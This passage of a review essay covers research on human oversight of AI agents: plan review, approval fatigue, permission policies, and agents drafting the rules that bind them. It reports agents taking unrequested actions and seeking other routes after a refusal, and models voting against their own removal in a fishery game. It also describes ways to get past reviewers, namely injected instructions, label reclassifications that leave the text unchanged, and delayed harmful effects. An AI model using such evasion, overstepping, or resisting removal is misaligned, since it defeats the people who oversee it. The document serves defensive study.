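- **Currency exchange:** One step covered both buying euros and selling dollars. The agent made only one tool call per main step, so it never sold the dollars.
- **Credit card payment:** The plan had no step for looking up the card's full number from its last five digits.
- **TV repair:** The last step, notifying the user, matched none of the agent's tools. In the published example, the agent booked the repair twice.

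The drafts for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded how often the agent got the right result. Edited plans have two scores, the first from people who only edited and the second from people who also checked the actions.

| Task | Draft score | Edited score | Right result, no involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
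|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

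Editing helped with the currency plan, but most people still missed the flaw. On the alarm task, editing made the results significantly worse. Checking actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Overall, neither editing nor checking reliably improved the results. Editing plans significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking actions increased effort. People were also less confident in whichever stage they had taken part in.

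Part of the damage to good plans comes from the scoring, because a plan that starts at 5 can't score any higher. But the alarm results show that some edits did real harm. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some found the plans too detailed, but a detail that looked unnecessary may have been a value the agent needed for its next call. The interface didn't show which call each step would become. Some edits may also have been attempts to help. The alarm task was to move Thursday's 7:30 a.m. alarm to 8:00 p.m., so anyone who assumed the evening time was a mistake and changed it to the morning would have lost marks.

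### Why flawed plans won trust

Among the participants who had to accept the drafts, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the flawed plans to give a correct result. Trust was almost unrelated to plan quality (rank correlation 0.06). Letting people edit the plans made no overall difference to how well their trust matched the plans' quality.

He et al. think the drafts were convincing because they were clearly organised and covered most of each request. One participant mostly left them unedited because "they looked fine". The currency plan mentioned both transactions, and a reader could see the problem only by remembering how the agent turned steps into calls. Trust in the credit card plan was more reasonable than its score suggests, since the agent got the right result in more than 70% of runs with the unedited draft. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, because at least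 80% of these participants trusted a plan that never worked.

GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the study appeared. Even with a plan that scored 5, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases, mostly because it chose wrong arguments or failed to produce a valid call. A current model would make far fewer of these mistakes, so checking its actions on such simple tasks would probably help less. Editing plans might do more harm on balance, because there would be fewer bad plans to repair and just as many ways to spoil a good one. The findings about trust depend less on the model, because newer models write fewer flawed plans but the remaining flaws are probably at least as hard to see.

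### Who writes the rules and how firmly software enforces them

Users can also limit an agent with rules that apply to every task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers and 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen of the systems let people limit the agent's scope, such as the folders it can open, 15 ask people to approve actions during the task, and 14 accept written policies. None used intent anchoring, the paper's term for having software compare the agent's actions with the user's request, although five of the surveyed papers proposed it.

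Wang and colleagues found that a policy's form and enforcement tend to vary with who writes it. End users mostly write policies in plain language, as in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, and the model may ignore them. Developers and administrators write configuration files or code, which software enforces by checking a tool call before it runs. People without technical skills therefore tend to get the weakest protection.

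The survey's data include exceptions. End users write four of the policy types it lists, and software enforces two of them: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission flags in GitHub's Copilot CLI. This suggests enforcement depends more on a policy's form than on who wrote it. A user who can express a limit as a short list gets much the same enforcement as a developer. But many limits people care about, such as "don't email anyone I wouldn't want to hear about this", don't fit in a list.

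### The argument for human authority over intent

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain the authority on what an agent is meant to do. Requests are rarely precise enough for software to check every action against them, and only the user knows some of the missing information. A model that judges another model's actions may be vulnerable to the same attacks. They argue that a rule such as "only read files in this folder" is more reliable because nobody has to guess what the user meant. They also point out that all 21 systems keep people involved.

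Wang and colleagues reject the objection that models are improving quickly and will soon make such decisions themselves. They argue that a better model would still lack information the user never gave it, and that having one model guard another remains circular however capable both become. They answer a second objection, that people can't approve everything a busy agent does, by proposing to ask less often and more clearly. They compare this with browser security warnings, which most people ignored until researchers simplified the wording and made safe choices automatic.

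The point about missing information is convincing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a remote server, but the user may have meant only the local copies. An agent can't work out which the user meant, however intelligent it is. This is a reason for the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action.

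The circularity argument is weaker. In auto mode, a second model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions injected there can't reach it directly. An attacker could still try to make the agent produce a harmful call that looks innocent.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) bears on the claim that people's own rules are more reliable. In its experiment, 113 participants with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance by choosing "allow",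 "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, every time | 60% | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model, then participant | 54% | 10.0 | 46% |
| Participant's own rules | 40% | 10.9 | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, though the difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half.

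Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user can reasonably accept help they didn't request. Everyone in the third group whom the agent asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it. But 15 of 31 also let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. A firm "never" worked as Wang and colleagues describe and blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions it covered, but people rarely chose it.

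### Whether companies deploy what works

Wang and colleagues treat the 21 systems as a natural experiment. They think companies have learned from experience that human involvement is more reliable than full automation. But companies may also choose a method because it is cheap, familiar or easy to explain, or because it makes the user responsible for mistakes.

The survey itself gives reasons to doubt that adoption shows effectiveness. It describes RTBAS, which asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced usefulness by only 2%, yet none of the 21 systems had adopted it. If a lack of adoption counts against intent anchoring, it should count against RTBAS too. Several deployed systems do rely on plain-language policies, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

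What companies deploy can also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, before the survey's cut-off. Auto mode looks a lot like intent anchoring because the second model checks whether the user authorised each action, so the survey's count of zero was probably already out of date. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that the only alternative to repeated approval in commercial agents is often a model that reviews actions.

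Users can still set rules, and auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But most actions now run without anyone looking at them first. By the survey's reasoning, this change would be evidence that automated review works, but the tests are better evidence of whether it does.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused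 about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results suggest that approving each action is often a weak safeguard in practice, although Wang and colleagues rate it as strong because nothing sensitive can run without consent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with more to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify changing the default. Still, the gap is too large for even a fairly big bias to reverse.

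The participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve or reject each action did much better, blocking 60% of the unrequested actions. They answered only 18 plain-language questions, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work with a coding agent.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, which supports the survey's point about intent. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, but the testers' results raise the question of how often such review happens.

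Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavier use might explain some of that gap, but a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

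Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval requests, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the request gave too little information to judge in 31. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

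### Approving a plan or approving each action

Reviewing a whole plan takes fewer decisions than approving each action, and it gives the reviewer different information. Someone who reviews the plan for John Doe's schedule in advance can see that his address is out of date, but can't check the body of the email because it hasn't been written yet. If the reviewer instead approves the email just before it goes out, they can see a false meeting time or a suspicious link, if they read that far.

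A plan also makes omissions visible. A reviewer may notice that a bank's agent has no step for checking the customer's identity. If the reviewer only approved actions one at a time, the agent would never request approval for a step it skipped. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Sending a file looks harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent copied customer records into it three steps earlier.

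Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve an action. This may mean that people read plans more carefully, but a plan covers many actions, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If a task produced 16 requests and users independently rejected 3% of them, the chance of at least one rejection would be

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

which is the same as for a plan. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the figure doesn't show how many bad plans they accepted.

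Other evidence from 2026 suggests that developers do take plans seriously. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 34% of developers gave agents a lot of independence in planning, the lowest share for any activity. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) drafted plans with agents to expose gaps before work began. One had two models write competing plans, borrow from each other and check the merged version. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found changes much less taxing to review after telling the agent exactly how to build something. Because these developers contributed to their plans, they may be better at finding flaws than He and colleagues' participants, who received a finished draft.

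Approving a plan once doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. In the design described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the planner can't change any files, but after the user approves its plan, the main agent has full access to every tool. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approving a plan is not permission to carry it out by any method. This is sound advice to users, but it doesn't restrict the agent. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* kept the plan in front of the agent throughout the task because they didn't rely on it to remember the plan.

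Many developers want an agent to check with them before it departs from the original plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted this, compared with 34% of the others. Software that enforced the plan could provide this check by stopping at the first call that didn't fit. It would need to tolerate small differences, or it would bring back the constant requests that plan approval was supposed to avoid.

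Approving each action ties consent more closely to what happens, especially if the user approves the exact call. Dongol proved that approving the exact call is safer than approving a tool. But the description a user reads may be wrong. In the first study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. Refusing an action may also fail to prevent its result, because agents often look for another way to reach it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

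*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing users the plan before the agent does anything consequential, then asking again about steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Users would have far fewer requests to read, but that may not be enough, since Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining requests would also have to show what an action will do, because a list of the files a command will delete is easier to judge than the command itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look, though they may simply have been more careful people.

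## Standing rules drafted by the agents they bind

Unlike a plan for one task, a standing rule applies to every later task, so a mistake in it can do harm for months. Models can draft standing rules quickly and cheaply, but the drafter may be the same kind of agent that the rule is supposed to restrain.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in dataspaces, systems that let companies exchange data under negotiated agreements. In the paper's example, an exporter shares certificates of origin, which record where goods were made, with a customer's agents. One of the exporter's own agents looks through the company's database and drafts the policy for sharing it.

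The policy binds the customer's agents, so the exporter's agent, which drafts it, has no obvious reason to make it lax. But the drafter reads column names and sample values from the database, and a customer might have planted an instruction in one of them. Lee and Lee therefore assume that an attacker may control any of the agents, and they treat the drafter and the agents it writes rules for as one party. If a company provides and receives data through the same agents, the drafter and the agents it binds are in fact the same.

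### Drafting and publishing

Under Lee and Lee's principle, an agent can be subject to a rule but never its author. An agent may draft a policy, but only a person may make the policy binding, by approving it for publication.

They state what this achieves as a proposition. Let M be everything published: the policies and the vocabulary that the policies use. No sequence of actions by an agent can change M if four conditions hold:

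1. Publishing is not among the agent's possible actions.
2. The publishing software requires an approval token from a separate service.
3. No sequence of the agent's actions can produce that token.
4. Every agreement uses the policy that the provider has stored at that moment.

Under these conditions, every right the agent holds was in M when the agent received it. The proof is very short because the conditions already assume nearly everything it needs. The fourth condition is the least obvious. Agents negotiate agreements, so an agent that could insert its own terms during a negotiation would gain rights without publishing anything. Lee and Lee tested this condition in 12 negotiations using existing connector software. Whenever the customer's side requested wider rights than the published ones, the provider's software replied with the published policy. They did not test the other three conditions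 with attacks.

The proposition covers authorization, meaning what the agent can bring about by itself, but not influence. If an agent drafts a harmful policy and a person approves it, M changes through a properly authorized act and all four conditions still hold. Lee and Lee try to limit influence in other ways. Reviewers see only what has changed, software flags changes that might widen access, and two people review each flagged draft. The approval token works only once and only for the exact text the person approved.

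### Ninety edits to one agreement

To find out how much a single approved edit could change, Lee and Lee wrote a sample agreement and fixed a list of 90 edits before running the test. The edits included adding a permission, narrowing a prohibition and deleting a duty. Software then evaluated the same set of requests before and after each edit. The set covered seven parties, eight purposes and eight actions. Six of the actions could each apply to 1,025 different selections of fields, which gives

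7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512 requests

Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what somebody could access or weakened a duty. Lee and Lee chose edits that an attacker might want, so this result doesn't estimate how often real drafts are dangerous. Six edits changed only how sensitive a field was supposed to be, and all six affected access even though the wording of the agreement stayed the same.

The certificate's fields belong to three classes. F0 holds public facts such as the country of origin, F1 holds commercial quantities such as weight, and F2 holds the identities of the exporter, the producer and the consignee (the company receiving the goods). The customer's main agent may read F0 and F1, and any agent it delegates to may read only F0. The provider also has a duty to anonymize F2. Suppose a draft moves the consignee from F2 to F0:

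| | Consignee in F2 | Consignee in F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent asks for the consignee | Refused | Allowed |
| Delegated agent asks for the consignee | Refused | Allowed |
| Fields the provider must anonymize | Exporter, producer, consignee | Exporter, producer |
| Text of the agreement | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The edit allows 80 requests that the software previously refused, 64 from the main agent and 16 from the delegated one. The main agent's permission is roughly to read any field classed F0 or F1. The edit changes the classification, which is stored outside the agreement, so comparing the agreement's old and new text shows no difference, and a busy reviewer may see only a corrected label.

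Checks of the text also had trouble with ordinary edits. Lee and Lee's conditions for flagging a change could be read in two ways. Under the first reading, the check flagged the deletion of a prohibition but not its narrowing, and it missed 33 of the 69 text edits that had an effect. Under the second, broader reading, it missed none of them but also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

To address reclassification, they propose keeping the classes in a central registry, which they have not yet built, and requiring review of every change. Another option is to show reviewers which decisions would change, since the software in the experiment had already found all 80 newly allowed requests. A reviewer is much less likely to overlook "The customer's agents can now see who receives the goods" than a change from F2 to F0.

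### Stating a duty and enforcing it

Approving a good rule achieves little if nothing enforces it. Lee and Lee compared two ways of carrying out the duty to anonymize F2. One told the model about the duty in its prompt, and the other used software at the tool call to remove the F2 fields from the result before the model received it. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases with the prompt and in none with the software.

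No model took part in this test, and the first figure follows from the setup, because a prompt can't stop a tool from returning data. The practical concern is whether models then reveal the data. In trials with nine model configurations, the final answer revealed a protected value in 56 of 219 adversarial cases when the duty was stated only in the prompt. One small open-weight model produced 47 of those leaks, and three configurations never leaked. With the software in place, there were no leaks. In separate trials, 27 of the 52 leaks were refusals in which the model quoted the protected value while declining to reveal it.

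The software works only on named fields. When a protected value appeared in free text, removing the F2 fields didn't help, and the value reached the model in all seven of the harder cases that Lee and Lee could score. Trade documents often contain remarks and scanned pages, so this could be a serious gap.

### How many approvers this takes

Suppose N companies each submit λ drafts per period. A share π are first publications, which always need close review, and software flags a share e of the rest. A central pool of K approvers, each able to do C reviews per period, can keep up if

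Nλ[π + (1 − π)e] ≤ KC

Lee and Lee set C at 20 and e at 0.71. If each company submits one draft every five periods (λ = 0.2) and 5% of drafts are first publications, one approver can serve 20 / (0.2 × 0.725) ≈ 138 companies. If each company submits one draft per period and all drafts are first publications, one approver can serve only 20 companies.

The true figure could be well outside this range. The value of e comes from 380 constructed drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks. If 90% of drafts were harmless, Lee and Lee estimate that software would flag about 17%, so each approver could serve many more companies. But the formula counts one review per flagged draft, although the design requires two reviewers, and the broad version of the check would flag more drafts. Each company could also review its own drafts and leave only changes to shared definitions to the central pool,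 but how much this would help depends on how common those changes are.

The experiment also counts flagged edits as sent to review, not as caught. Approval fatigue makes it doubtful that people would catch most of them, especially those that look like corrected labels.

### How good the drafts are

A model can write a bad rule even without an attacker. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules that software enforces on agents. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The researchers had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules for three kinds of agent. Its rules stopped 87.26% of risky actions by coding agents and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The researchers' own rules prevented violations in all eight.

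Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for household robots. Recall normally means the share of risky cases that the rules stop, but they also describe the 95.56% that way. The rules missed about 29% of the risky cases if the labels are right, but if the labels were swapped, about 29% of the actions the rules stopped were harmless.

Their examples include both kinds of mistake. One rule was too permissive because it didn't classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. Another was meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids but banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. A driving rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane.

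*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a newer system in which a model translates a company's written policy into rules and ordinary software then checks them. The checks found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One of the shop's draft rules blocked every tool until the agent had verified the customer's identity. This included the two tools that verify identity, so the agent could never have helped anyone. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but one of its rules would still have blocked every tool call by the airline's agent.

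These checks can't detect a rule that works as written but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model instead wrote a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

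With the corrected rules, the share of record changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline's agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop's. The airline agent's chance of succeeding at the same task in both of two attempts also rose significantly, from 27.4% to 40.6%, while the shop agent's did not change significantly. The airline's violation rate fell partly because its agent made only a third as many changes, but the shop's agent made nearly as many as before.

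More than half of the shop's remaining violations (21 of 40) involved two requirements that the model had never turned into rules. One concerned where refunds may go, and the other banned exchanging an item for itself. The researchers' hand-written test rules had also missed these violations, and they noticed only when a second model reviewed a sample of the calls. Until then, they had measured the violation rate as 3.3%, which was too low because the test left out the same two requirements as the model's rules.

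### What a solver can prove

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for gaps in model-drafted rules. The model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. The system describes every possible tool call by a fixed set of facts, such as whether the call sends data outside the company and where its arguments came from. Because each fact has a limited number of values, the solver can cover every combination.

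People also write assertions, which are properties that the rules must guarantee. For each assertion A, the solver looks for a combination of facts r and a decision v such that

r is possible, the rules give v for r, and A is false for r and v

Suppose requirement A forbids sending data to any recipient named in untrusted text, but the model has drafted a rule that covers only email. The solver might return a counterexample in which the rules allow a chat message to a recipient named on an untrusted web page. The model then revises the rule, and the solver searches again. If the solver finds that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the rules satisfy A for every combination of facts, which a test on a few hundred attacks could not do.

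But the proof covers only the assertions that somebody wrote. If nobody wrote one about refunds, a refund to a stranger's card violates no assertion, and the solver reports nothing. The proof also assumes that the facts are correct. In ActGov, a language model supplies some of them while the agent is working, including where certain arguments came from. If the model marks a stranger's address as the user's own, the rules may allow the call, and the proof will still be valid. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also distinguishes a rule that always gives the same answer from one that gives the right answer.

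Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that let software work out how each new rule changes an agent's total privileges. Progent's solver similarly checks whether new rules only narrow the old ones. Such a comparison would miss Lee and Lee's six reclassifications if it used only the text of the rules, but it could catch them if it also had each field's old and new classes.

In tests on AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against ActGov with any of four models. With ActGov, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 60.0% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% without a defense and 30.0% with DRIFT. GPT-5.5 drafted ActGov's rules over ten rounds of revision, with people reviewing them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the human review, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks under the best resulting rules. The automated version also had fewer rounds and less data, so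 the difference doesn't show how much the reviewers contributed.

The AgentDyn results probably overstate how well ActGov would do on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the training and test data by task-attack pairs, and every completion rate is a multiple of 1/60, which suggests that the test included all 60 of the benchmark's tasks. If so, the rules had been fitted to tasks like those in the test. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. A company that added new tools could face the same problem until it had the rules redrafted.

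### The case for model drafting

The strongest argument for letting models draft rules is that they can cover more of a policy than people have covered by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a safety policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of them by hand, and a model-based system covered more. Drafting can also take little computing power. Yu and colleagues used a fairly small open-weight model on their own hardware, and the finished rules can be enforced without a model. Their rules did about as well as a handwritten set, though the test was too small to show that the two were equally good.

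When Mondl and colleagues replayed ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record, their rules blocked between 94% and 100% of them. They present this coverage as a strength, but an agent that can hardly ever update a record would be of little use to a hospital. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents may simply not have done this. If so, agents that knew about the rules might do much better, but Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether agents could still finish their work under the rules. A model, GPT-5.2, drafted the policy, and a hospital might not want all 88 rules.

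Models can also learn rules from records of an agent's earlier runs, so that the rules fit the work the agent does. The quality of those records limits the quality of the rules. In *AgentGuardian* (2026), a system that learns permissions from ordinary runs, smaller models made planning mistakes that carried over into the rules.

### Self-interest and poisoned sources

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models write rules that favor themselves. In its game, five agents share a fishery, propose laws as short programs, vote on them and are bound by the ones that pass. In the harshest version, the lake can't feed everyone, and a law can remove members from the group. Seven of the eight models were less likely to vote for their own bill when a preview showed that it would remove them instead of another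 agent. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own bills 85% of the time when they would remove another agent and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself.

An agent drafting rules about trade data has much less at stake than one voting on its own removal. ActGov provides a more relevant comparison, although it wasn't designed to test for self-interest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 53.3% of the AgentDyn tasks under rules it had drafted, and about 30% under rules drafted by either of two other models. This could be favoritism, but attacks were about equally rare under all three sets of rules, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have been better at drafting.

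The fishery results are also a reason not to replace human approvers with models. Rehm tested one law that removed a member, varying only when it took effect and what the voters saw. It passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the removal was delayed and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them mentioned the removal when explaining their votes. A drafter under an attacker's influence could exploit this by delaying a rule's harmful effect. *AgentCity* (2026) nevertheless proposes that agents write the operating rules, software carries them out and people settle disputes. According to Rehm, its developers have not reported a completed evaluation.

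Poisoned source material seems the more pressing risk for companies, because it doesn't depend on the model having goals of its own. ActGov's drafting model reads records of attacks, including the attackers' own text. Its prompt lets it use this evidence to justify restrictions but never new permissions. The rule is sensible, but it is only advice to a model reading text written to mislead it. The solver would catch a bad permission only if that permission broke one of the assertions. Lee and Lee point out that the automated version also drops the step in which administrators confirm the rules.

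A company can reduce this risk by choosing what the drafter reads. In NOMOS, a model drafts the rules from the company's written policy, which outsiders normally can't edit. Rules drafted without studying real tasks and attacks fit them less well, but a company could still use that material to test the finished rules, as Yu and colleagues did with old conversations. A planted instruction could then distort a test result but couldn't add a permission to the draft.
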